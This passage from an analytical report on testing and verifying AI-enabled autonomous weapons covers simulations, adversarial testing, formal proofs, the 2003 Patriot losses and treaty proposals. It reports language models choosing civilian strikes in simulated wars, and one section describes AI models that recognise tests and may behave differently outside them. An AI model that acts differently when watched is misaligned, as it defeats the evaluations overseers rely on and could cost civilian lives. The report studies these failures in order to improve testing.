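A field trial can reveal that dust on the lens makes a tractor look like a launcher. Testers cannot safely have a bus full of people pull up two seconds before impact, but they can simulate this thousands of times with the bus in different places. A simulation will not reveal the problem with dust, however, unless someone has programmed dust into it.

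In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic (2023) prefer data from actual conditions when the risks are especially high. Testers can partly check a simulation by running the same few hundred cases in the simulator and under actual conditions. If the weapon estimates p as 0.9 for a simulated launcher and 0.6 for the real one, they should not rely on a clean record from the simulator.

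An adversarial team plays the enemy and tries to make the weapon fail. The 3/n formula does not apply to its work, because the team picks the hardest cases it can find instead of sampling at random. Suppose one paint pattern in a million makes the weapon mistake an ambulance for a launcher. Random trials would almost certainly miss the pattern, and their failure rate would be accurate for ordinary traffic, but an enemy who discovered the pattern could use it every day.

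Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, suggest questions for such a team. They ask whether a weapon that recognises people by their faces or postures can cope with disguise, camouflage and decoys, and whether it can tell that someone is wounded or surrendering. They also want developers to assess each autonomous function and how the functions interact, since a fault in one can cause problems in another. For example, a navigation error of 50 metres could lead a weapon to count the bystanders in the wrong street. Separate tests of the navigation and the counting might miss this, because the error would be harmless on the way to the target and the count would be correct for the street the weapon saw.

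Testers also need a baseline for the weapon's error rate. A wrongful strike in one trial out of 1,000 would be an improvement if human crews make that mistake in one out of 100, but not if they make it in one out of 5,000. Regan and Davidovic want testers to compare a weapon with the available alternatives, including people, in different environments. The fairest way is to put crews through the same trials, with the same pictures and time to decide.

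Regan and Davidovic would also keep testing a weapon throughout its life and repeat some tests in each new environment. As the software changes, somebody must decide when it has become a new weapon that needs a full set of tests, and when only one component needs retesting. An army could also introduce the weapon gradually. Regan and Davidovic quote a comparison with junior doctors, who take on riskier tasks without supervision as they gain experience. The comparison is helpful, but a hospital usually finds out what happened to the patient, and an army will learn much less from early use if nobody checks who was in the vehicles.

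### Written scenarios

In June 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, published *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a set of 43 scenarios for discussing autonomous weapons. The scenarios take place on land, at sea and in the air, 29 of them in a war between two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, and 14 in a later conflict between Alpha and an armed group.

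Each scenario describes a military situation and options for using an autonomous weapon. It also lists variables, such as the reliability of the intelligence or the number of civilians nearby, each with a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. Users add their own weapon, doctrine and rules of engagement to assess an existing weapon or work out what capabilities a future one would need. Persi Paoli and colleagues supply legal questions but no answers, so testers still lack correct answers against which to check the rule's choices.

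In one scenario, a Beta supply convoy is heading for a canal bridge. The convoy includes two armoured vehicles, two military lorries and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles carries special munitions or parts for air defences, but Alpha does not know which. Civilian traffic mixes with the convoy, and the weather is getting worse. Alpha's forces may attack only military objectives that they have positively identified.

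Suppose four similar lorries approach the bridge, each with one driver. One carries munitions that will kill 12 people, and the other three are ordinary traffic. Destroying all four would kill four people and save 12, so a weapon following a welfare-maximising rule that counts every death equally would attack them all if it could not wait. No trial with a single vehicle would reveal this behaviour. The orders forbid the attack because nobody has identified the military lorry. A team that worked through the case would see that the rule needs a constraint against attacking a group to hit one unidentified member.

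In the uncertain version, the attack would kill more people than it saved if there were more than 12 such lorries, so the rule needs an estimate of how many there are. If the rule's proposer has not said where that estimate would come from, the team has found a gap in the specification.

The convoy scenario has seven variables with three versions each, which makes 2,187 combinations, although some may not make sense. A discussion group will get through only a few. If somebody turned the descriptions into numbers, a computer could run the rule on every combination and list the cases in which a small change reversed the decision. People could then discuss those cases first.

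However, passing 43 scenarios would not mean that the failure rate was below 3/43, because Persi Paoli and colleagues did not draw them at random from the situations an army will meet. The scenarios are more useful for finding disagreements about the law, and UNIDIR also presents them as a way for states to compare their interpretations of it. If British and French officers give different answers about the convoy, a weapon that they share cannot satisfy both with the same settings.

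### Language models in a simulated war

The best larger-scale test of targeting decisions so far uses general-purpose language models. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each crisis, six copies of one model played six countries for 14 turns. Each country chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets. The crises all began in the same way except for their location, with a third set in the South China Sea, a third in eastern Europe and a third in the Middle East.

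Drinkall's benchmark counts strikes on purely civilian targets, which are among the few decisions that nearly everyone would call wrong, and strikes on dual-use targets, which may be lawful. Drinkall does not claim to know the correct decisions. The benchmark also assigns each of these strikes an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three historical attacks of the same type. For example, a strike on a bridge counts as five deaths and a strike on a hospital as 210.

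| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

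All three models chose to attack civilian targets in some simulations. LLaMA-3.1 did so significantly more often than Gemini-2.5, but the other differences between models could be due to chance. With 30 simulations per model, the estimates are rough. Gemini-2.5 attacked a civilian target in five of its 30 simulations, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%. Even a model that attacked no civilian targets in 30 simulations could have a true rate of up to about 10%.

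LLaMA-3.1 attacked civilians in two-thirds of its simulations, but each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so civilian strikes made up only about 1.4% of the possible total. The share of simulations seems more relevant than the share of actions to an army that plans to use a model for a whole campaign.

The increase in expected deaths over time is probably the most useful finding for people who design tests. Mavi and colleagues (2025), whose work Drinkall discusses, used a simpler method in which they gave models unlawful orders and recorded whether the models refused. A model could do well on these single orders and still choose worse targets after ten turns of fighting. Testers should therefore include missions as long as the ones the army intends to fly.

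Drinkall's comparison of regions is a consistency test of the kind described earlier. Gemini-2.5 chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, although the crisis was otherwise the same. Most of the other regional differences were too small to distinguish from chance. A proposer whose weapon showed a difference between regions should have to explain it, though the difference might be defensible.

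The benchmark has serious limits as evidence about weapons. The models played governments with their own interests and did not control drones or apply a welfare rule. Half the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. All three models are out of date, and newer ones might do better or worse.

A score based on expected deaths would also be a poor test of a welfare-maximising rule, because it leaves out the lives that a strike would save. A rule that accepted 30 deaths to save 1,000 people would score worse than one that accepted five deaths and saved no one. And because the estimates come from the death tolls of individual attacks, a strike on a power station counts as only ten deaths, which excludes people who die later because the water pumps have stopped.

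### Models that recognise a test

Trials can also fail to resemble real use because the software behaves differently when it detects a trial. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that some general-purpose AI models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. If someone built a weapon on such a model, testers could no longer assume that a clean trial record would carry over to combat, although the finding does not show that the model would behave worse outside a test.

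Suppose the model recognises 99% of trials as tests and never fires wrongly in those, but fires wrongly in one in 100 of the cases it does not recognise as tests. In 3,000 trials, only about 30 would show how it behaves in war, and it has a 74% chance of getting through all 30 without a mistake. The testers would then report a failure rate below one in 1,000 when the rate in combat was one in 100. Running more trials of the same kind would help only slowly. Published cases such as UNIDIR's may be especially easy to recognise, since they could have been in the model's training data.

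A better approach is to run the software during real missions without connecting it to the weapon, and to record what it would have done. The software then receives the same data as in combat and is less able to detect that its output has no effect. But the testers may never find out what was in a vehicle that nobody attacked or searched.

Limiting the model to describing the scene also helps. If ordinary software applies the weights, the same inputs will produce the same answer in a trial and in a war, so testers can concentrate on whether the model's descriptions change. A small recognition system trained only on pictures of vehicles is also less likely to have learned what a test is, though it can still behave differently on a test range because the light or the background is different.

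### Who has to test the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. It does not specify how many trials the state must run, what failure rate is acceptable or whether anyone outside the government may see the results. The United States is not a party to the protocol but conducts similar reviews under its own policy. Regan and Davidovic point out that the country discloses how its reviews work but not their findings on particular weapons.

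Legal reviewers of a welfare-maximising weapon should examine the full range of weights that a commander could enter, because a review at a weight of three would not show that the weapon was lawful at a weight of one. The reviewers could approve a minimum weight and require the manufacturer to block lower ones.

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which covers autonomous weapons from design and testing to use. A weapon must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Weapons without an exemption also need a review by senior officials before development and deployment (Department of Defense, 2023).

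These requirements are sensible, but "minimise" has no numerical threshold, so two officials could look at the same 3,000 clean trials and disagree about whether they were enough. Outsiders also cannot check how strictly the Pentagon applies the policy because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), it has disclosed little about specific weapons.

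The policy is also under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it in a memorandum on speeding up the use of AI. The deadline was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth with concerns about any version that compressed testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. A Senate committee has drafted its own rules for autonomous weapons, while the House version of the defence bill gives the Pentagon more freedom. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Senate rules' path through Congress as uncertain. A reviewer needs to check which version of the policy applied when a weapon was tested.

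Tests also need independent reviewers. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to 46 staff, about half its previous size. The office approves test plans and reports to Congress, so it is well placed to notice when a manufacturer has defined failure too narrowly or left abandoned test runs out of its results. It will probably catch fewer of these problems with half the staff.

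DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called ASIMOV to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to deal with it. The lack of agreed correct answers is a problem here too, but measuring difficulty requires less agreement than measuring correctness. If 98 of 100 officers reject a strike, the case is easy, and a weapon that would carry it out should fail. If the officers split evenly, the case is hard, and the test could be whether the weapon refers it to a person.

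## Proving properties of the rule mathematically

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a model of the weapon has a stated property. Unlike trials, which only sample the situations a weapon might face, a proof can cover every situation within the model. However, it establishes only the stated property, and only for the model rather than the weapon itself.

### Model checking

One widely used method is *model checking*. Engineers model the system as a set of *states*, each a complete description of the system at one moment, and *transitions*, the steps between states. They then specify a property, such as "the weapon never starts to fire while its camera reports a red cross". A program begins at the initial state and follows every transition until it has visited every state the system can reach. If the property fails anywhere, the program prints the steps that led to the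 failure.

Suppose a weapon can be searching, tracking or firing, and its camera either reports a red cross or does not, which makes six states. The weapon checks for a cross only when it starts tracking, and the engineers want to prove that it never fires while the camera reports one. A model checker would immediately find a fault in which the weapon starts tracking a van, the van turns so that its cross comes into view, and the weapon fires. Trials would miss this if no van happened to turn between the check and firing. If the engineers add a second check just before firing, the property holds, but it covers only the moment of firing, not a cross that comes into view while the missile is in flight.

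The number of states doubles with each yes-or-no fact about the weapon and its surroundings, so twenty facts give about a million states and forty give about a trillion. Engineers therefore simplify the model. In the example, a single fact ("the camera reports a cross") replaces all the pictures the camera could take, so the proof cannot show whether the camera's report is correct.

### An aircraft that picks the least bad plan

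*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applies model checking to a program that makes ethical choices for an unmanned civilian aircraft. An earlier version, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes the program in detail. The program normally follows the rules of the air. When no ordinary plan works, it gets emergency plans from a separate planner, each with a list of the ethical principles it might violate. The general ranking treats harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. Each scenario has its own more specific list.

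In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land. Higher numbers mean more serious violations.

| Landing site | Principles at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

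The program compares the most serious violations first and then the lesser ones, so it chooses the road. It records only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly. It therefore ranks a field with one person in it the same as a field with 100, whereas a welfare-maximising rule would rank them differently.

Dennis and colleagues also ran the model checker on a different scenario, in which another aircraft is approaching head-on and the right turn required by the rules has failed. The remaining plans are to turn left, make an emergency landing or return to base. In the model, the other aircraft could appear or disappear at any point, and each plan could succeed or fail. For each of four principles, they proved that whenever the chosen plan violated it, every other untried plan violated a principle at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. The team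 leaves open how well the method would scale.

This property is slightly weaker than "the program picks the best plan". In the fuel scenario, landing among the power lines would satisfy it, because the road also puts infrastructure at risk and the other field puts people at risk. Dennis and colleagues say that similar properties can establish that the program always picks the best plan.

The 2016 article claims only that the program chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the program believes that a crowded field is empty, it may land there without contradicting the proof. The proof also doesn't show that the planner listed the right violations. In the earlier version, the team wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario.

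Such a proof also doesn't show that the ranking is right. In a third scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on towards an aircraft with people aboard. The text of the earlier version gives hitting the other aircraft the highest number, 4, and damaging its own aircraft the lowest, 1, but the printed code has these two numbers swapped. This is presumably a slip, since the program turns left as intended. But a program that used the printed numbers and treated higher ones as worse, as the text describes, would carry straight on, and it could still be proved to have picked the least bad plan according to its ranking.

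Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a real mistake of this kind. They programmed a simulated smart home to follow the doctrine of double effect, and it did not evacuate people from a fire at night. People needed the lights on to get out, but the designers had given the lights a value of −1, for the electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. The software correctly applied the doctrine, which forbids bad means, so even this small negative value ruled out turning on the lights.

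Dennis and Fisher's remedy is to check the program against scenarios with an obvious answer, for example by trying to prove that the home always evacuates when there is a fire. A weapon's reviewer could ask for similar proofs, for example that the weapon never fires at someone it has identified as surrendering.

### Why constraints are easier to prove than maximisation

Compare two statements that a manufacturer might want to prove:

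- The weapon never fires when its sensors report a listed condition.
- The weapon always maximises welfare.

Proving that a weapon will never make a forbidden attack requires a definition of the forbidden condition and a reliable sensor signal for it. If every command to fire has to pass through a small program that blocks forbidden attacks, as in Arkin's governor, engineers need to prove only that this program works and that nothing can bypass it. They don't have to verify the rest of the software, however complicated it is.

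A proof that the program blocks an attack whenever the camera reports a red cross is worth little without a measured failure rate for the camera. If the camera misses one cross in 100, the program does nothing in those cases. If the camera never reports a cross, the proof still holds, even for a weapon that attacks every ambulance it meets.

Proving that the rule's choice maximises welfare requires a correct model of the consequences. Proving that software picks the top option from a list is fairly easy. Dennis and Fisher did something similar for a robot that ranked its tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, by giving the robot every possible combination of comparisons between two or three tasks. But the top option maximises welfare only if the list is complete and the estimates used to rank the options are right.

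In the launcher example, the strike threshold of 0.59 was based on a 30% chance that the launcher would fire while the weapon waited. If the true chance is 60%, the threshold should be about 0.42. At p = 0.5, a weapon still using 0.59 would wait, leading to 4.6 expected deaths instead of the four expected from striking, even if engineers had proved that it followed its formula.

Even with a perfect model, it is harder to verify that a plan maximises welfare than that it obeys a prohibition. Suppose a weapon has to make ten decisions in a row, with four options each time. An engineer can check that a plan never includes firing at a marked ambulance by looking at its ten steps, but may have to compare the plan with 1,048,575 others to check that it maximises welfare. If someone then adds a fifth option, the plan may no longer be the best one, although it still contains no forbidden attack.

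*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) proved a general version of this. Checking a plan for forbidden acts takes time proportional to its length. Checking that it leads to the best reachable outcome is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Double effect is also hard to check, because the checker may have to try removing many combinations of effects from the plan to find out whether a harm was a means to the goal.

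These results describe the worst cases, but a weapon that chooses once between three options is easy to check. They also apply only to checking a single finished plan. Proving that a weapon will never produce a forbidden plan in any situation can be about as hard as checking for welfare maximisation, so it helps to put the constraint in a small separate program.

The constraints that engineers can prove a weapon obeys are also simpler than the legal duties. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, writes that constraints give mathematical certainty that a system will never reach a particular state, but argues that no known governor could judge whether an attack is proportionate. For example, engineers could prove that a weapon never fires when it predicts more than three civilian deaths, but they could not prove that three is the right limit.

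A project at the Naval Postgraduate School in California aims to show that no technological limitation prevents unmanned vehicles from being subject to the same kind of ethical constraints as people. That seems too optimistic for any constraint that depends on recognising a civilian.

### A choice that no program can always get right

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue that there are moral choices no computer can make. Their argument uses the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

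Englert and colleagues imagine an engineer with a criminal past who delivers the control software for a railway switch. A robot guard has the complete source code. It must release her if the software is safe and detain her if the software would ever send a train into a group of workers. But she could have written software that simulates another program and sends the train into the workers only if that program stops. To judge every such case correctly, the robot would have to solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The robot therefore cannot always make the right choice, even though it has all the information and one choice is clearly right.

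In the military version, drones inspect the autopilots of road convoys and must use deadly force if and only if terrorists have tampered with the software.

The theorem implies very little about actual weapons. It rules out a method that works for every possible program, but one may still work for the programs people actually write. Englert and colleagues concede that the difficult cases may be rare and artificial. A real autopilot also has limited memory, so a checker could in principle search all its states, though this might take far too long. The guard could also reject any software that came without a proof of safety, which would keep out every dangerous program along with some harmless ones.

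Englert and colleagues similarly recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a specification, the software and a machine-checkable proof. They also think their result supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but it seems a weak reason for one, because a decoy or an old map is far more likely than the halting problem to cause a weapon to kill the wrong people.

### Proofs about what a camera sees

A proof that includes the camera must also cover its recognition software, which is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of learned numbers, called parameters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools can verify neural networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.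 The problems involved networks as large as an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

Size is therefore less of an obstacle than it was, but the properties being proved are still modest. For image classifiers, the usual property is that a tiny change to a particular picture does not change the answer. One network in the competition sorts very small photographs into ten categories and gets 83.5% of them right. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and would stay right if each colour value shifted by up to two steps out of 255. A similar network got 57.2% right, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay right under shifts of up to eight steps for 35.5% of the photographs. Another set of problems covers camera movements of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre.

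Mud on a lens or a heater inside a wooden decoy launcher changes a picture far more than that. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a network may keep mistaking a tractor for a launcher when the picture changes slightly.

Engineers prove stability partly because nobody can write down which of all possible pictures show an ambulance. Useful properties are easier to state for ACAS Xu, a family of networks, each with about 13,000 parameters, that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes only five numbers describing the aircraft's situation, so engineers can specify what it should do over whole ranges of those numbers. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), an early tool called Reluplex proved ten such properties, although the computation it needed grew exponentially with the size of the network.

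Some work on vision is moving towards verifying networks against more realistic changes. In a case study, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) verifies a runway-recognition network against changes in the camera's viewpoint. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) observes that in practice, engineers often just test a network on data they held back from its training. For now, a reviewer should expect a measured failure rate for a weapon's camera and a proof only for the simpler software that acts on the camera's output.

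The verification tools can also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool that came fourth, and one for the winner. They hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

### When proofs become cheap

Vibecheck, which came second, settled 3,108 problems. Two people built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. AI systems now also write machine-checked proofs of hard mathematical theorems. Proving properties of a weapon's software is therefore likely to take much less human work, and a manufacturer might soon supply hundreds of proofs with each weapon.

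A computer can check every step of those proofs, but a person still has to decide whether they prove the right things. "The weapon never fires at a vehicle that its camera labels an ambulance" looks very similar to "the weapon never fires at an ambulance", but only the first is a statement about software. A reviewer with limited time should read the statements, definitions and assumptions first.

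It would also help to ask the manufacturer to put deliberate errors in the weapon's model and rerun the proofs. If somebody reverses the ranking of harms and every proof still succeeds, none of them shows that the ranking is right.

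## Limiting and monitoring use where the situation was not foreseen

Trials and proofs cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Sooner or later, a weapon will meet an *unanticipated context*, a situation that neither its specification nor its tests cover. This can happen in three ways:

- A situation left out of the tests: engineers tested a weapon in summer, and it recognises launchers partly by their warm engines. In January, farmers leave their lorries running all night so that the diesel doesn't freeze.
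- A consideration left out of the formula: the weapon correctly identifies a launcher, but a ceasefire began 20 minutes ago and the formula has no term for a ceasefire. The strike may restart the war.
- A change the enemy makes on purpose: false satellite-navigation signals cause the weapon to miscalculate its position. It attacks in the next valley, which its commander had ruled out because people live there. Decoys are another example.

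Different unforeseen situations need different remedies. If the weapon was not tested in winter, testers can add winter trials. If its decision rule does not account for a ceasefire, more trials would not reveal the omission as long as testers mark every strike on a real launcher as correct. If the enemy sends false navigation signals, a fix may work only until the enemy tries something else.

The difficulty of knowing in advance which facts matter is a version of the *frame problem*. The problem began in logic, as the question of how a program can work out what an action leaves unchanged without checking every fact. Philosophers broadened it to ask how anyone picks out the few relevant facts. For example, a soldier who hears church bells at an odd hour may wonder whether the war has stopped, but an engineer is unlikely to think of listing bells among a weapon's inputs.

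Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, argues that sophisticated autonomous weapons would have to solve the frame problem, and that the complex software needed to solve it would expose them to hacking. AI models have since become much better at picking out relevant facts than hand-written programs were, so the problem looks less daunting than it did in 2015. The worry about hacking still seems right, because an enemy could announce a false ceasefire through the same radio receiver that a weapon uses to receive news of a real one.

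The frame problem is worse for a welfare-maximising rule than for a constraint. A ban on firing at a red cross depends only on whether the target displays one, whereas a welfare-maximising rule must take into account anything that affects anyone's welfare.

### When the written rules run out

The best argument for a single principle is that it still applies when no written rule covers the situation. Suppose a drone finds six enemy soldiers digging through the ruins of a house to reach ten civilians in the cellar, who will die if nobody gets them out. The soldiers are generally still lawful targets, because rescuing civilians is not the same as surrendering. A lawyer might argue that the deaths in the cellar count towards proportionality, but a weapon that follows a fixed list of rules may have no rule about rescuers and may attack. A welfare-maximising weapon has a reason to hold fire even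 without such a rule, because the attack would lead to 16 deaths.

However, the weapon will hold fire only if it correctly identifies what the soldiers are doing. Suppose its designers trained the recognition software on thousands of pictures of soldiers digging, nearly all of them digging trenches. The software may report with 97% confidence that these soldiers are preparing a position from which to shell a town, in which case the principle would clearly require an attack. Calibration would not have prevented this error. The 97% figure may have been accurate for the pictures evaluators used to check it, but none of those pictures showed a rescue.

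The calculation also gives no sign that anything is wrong. The weapon takes the action with the best total, whether its estimates rest on 10,000 similar cases or on none. A designer can end a list of rules with an instruction to stop if no other rule applies, which makes some gaps visible. This instruction would not protect the rescuers, because the rule that permits attacks on soldiers applies to them.

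### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, although it had human crews and so was not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense.

The first loss was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry, which found the following sequence:

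1. Before take-off, the ground crew checked the Tornado's *identification friend or foe* (IFF) system, which answers coded radio signals to show that an aircraft is friendly. It passed. It later failed, most likely because it lost power, and the aircrew did not know.
2. As the Tornado descended towards its base, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have.
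3. The Patriot battery sent an encrypted IFF signal and received no reply. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.
4. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.
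5. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they fired. If they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Register (2004) reports that on 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18C returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, so narrowing the criteria for anti-radiation missiles after the first loss would not have saved White.

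The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But in the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. The automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

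The crews' training also did not match the situation they faced. According to a US Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500, and testers would have needed more than 60,000 sorties without a loss to rule out a rate that high. Better testing was only part of what was needed, because the military went to war with a weakness it already knew about. The encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it.

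### What a weapon can do when it is unsure

A designer could add software that detects unfamiliar inputs and stops the weapon from relying on its usual estimates, but detecting them is difficult. For *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable a new picture was. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to pictures of animals and vehicles. Researchers have since developed other methods, but any detector can miss unfamiliar scenes or raise false alarms.

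Suppose a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If ten scenes in 1,000 are unfamiliar, it flags nine of them and about 50 familiar ones. Roughly five alarms in six are false, so operators may learn to ignore the alarms. If the army then moves the weapon to a region where half the scenes are unfamiliar, most alarms will be correct, but the detector will miss 50 unfamiliar scenes for every 1,000 scenes it checks.

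The testers could only measure the 90% on unfamiliar scenes that somebody had thought of, so a reviewer should ask which scenes they used. The detector also would not help with the ceasefire, since the launcher would look just like those in the training pictures.

**Holding fire.** The weapon could hold fire whenever the detector raises an alarm. In the launcher example with no option to wait, this is better than firing only if fewer than 30% of the vehicles that trigger an alarm are launchers. A proposer who counts the bystanders saved by holding fire must also count the people whom the spared launchers kill. An enemy who learns about this default could also paint launchers in strange patterns to set off the alarm and stop the weapon from firing.

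There is still a good case for holding fire by default. Nobody is likely to know what share of unfamiliar vehicles are launchers, so comparing that share with 30% may be impossible. A mistaken strike also cannot be undone, while a person may be able to attack the launcher later with another weapon. And if the doubt is about whether someone is a civilian, the law requires the attacker to presume that they are protected.

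The weapon could instead send its pictures to an operator and wait for the operator to decide. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) warns that teaming humans with machines is not enough by itself to prevent accidents. It cites aerospace research in which more autonomy sometimes increased operators' workload and made it hard for them to understand the machine in time to intervene.

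American policy requires these weapons' controls to be "readily understandable to trained operators", according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Clear controls would help, but the Patriot crew had only a minute, and a drone may have no radio link.

If handing over is just another option in the welfare calculation, the weapon may not choose it. Suppose the radio link works 60% of the time. When it works, expected deaths are 7.1p, the same as in the waiting option, where p is the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. When it fails, the weapon leaves the vehicle alone, and expected deaths are 12p. The average is about 9.1p. At p = 0.5, that is 4.5 deaths, more than the four expected from striking at once.

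The weapon would therefore fire based on a doubtful estimate of p, without trying to contact anyone. A designer who wants it to refer unfamiliar cases to a person has to make referral a constraint. The designer must also decide what the weapon does when nobody answers, which usually means choosing again between striking and holding fire.

### Narrowing the operating limits

Unlike all these responses, operating limits can reduce harm even if the weapon never detects a problem. Suppose a hidden fault makes a weapon mistake tractors for launchers, and each mistaken strike kills three people. A limit of two attacks per flight caps the deaths from this fault at six per flight, even if nobody foresaw the mistake.

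Shorter flights also leave less time for the situation to change. If civilians arrive on a road at random, once every ten hours on average, the chance that some will arrive during a flight is about 5% for a half-hour flight and about 55% for an eight-hour flight.

In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* gives more detail and suggests, for example, allowing those it would not ban to be used only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The UN expert group considered similar limits in a December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on a later draft from July 2026.

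| Subject | ICRC proposals | UN expert group's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable effects | Ban weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain | July 2026: ban use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires |
| People as targets | Ban weapons that target people directly | July 2026: no such ban |
| Objects as targets | Only objects that are military by nature | December 2025: the same restriction; July 2026: removed |
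| Time and place | Limit duration, area and scale | December 2025: limit duration, area and number of attacks, within a defined perimeter |
| Stopping the weapon | Human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | December 2025: timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon disables or destroys itself |

The July draft also required that weapons be tested in realistic and varied conditions and that their functions be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC called the draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations but wanted to restore the restriction on target types, because a civilian bus borrowed for military use is much more likely than a tank to be a civilian object by the time of the strike.

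Unforeseen situations could still arise under these limits. A weapon that miscalculates its position can leave its permitted area without detecting it, and a bus can enter that area in the second minute of a half-hour flight. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object under attack, so a commander cannot fully carry it out when switching the weapon on. Tight limits make the commander's assumptions more likely to hold, but a person or machine still has to check the target after the weapon is switched on.

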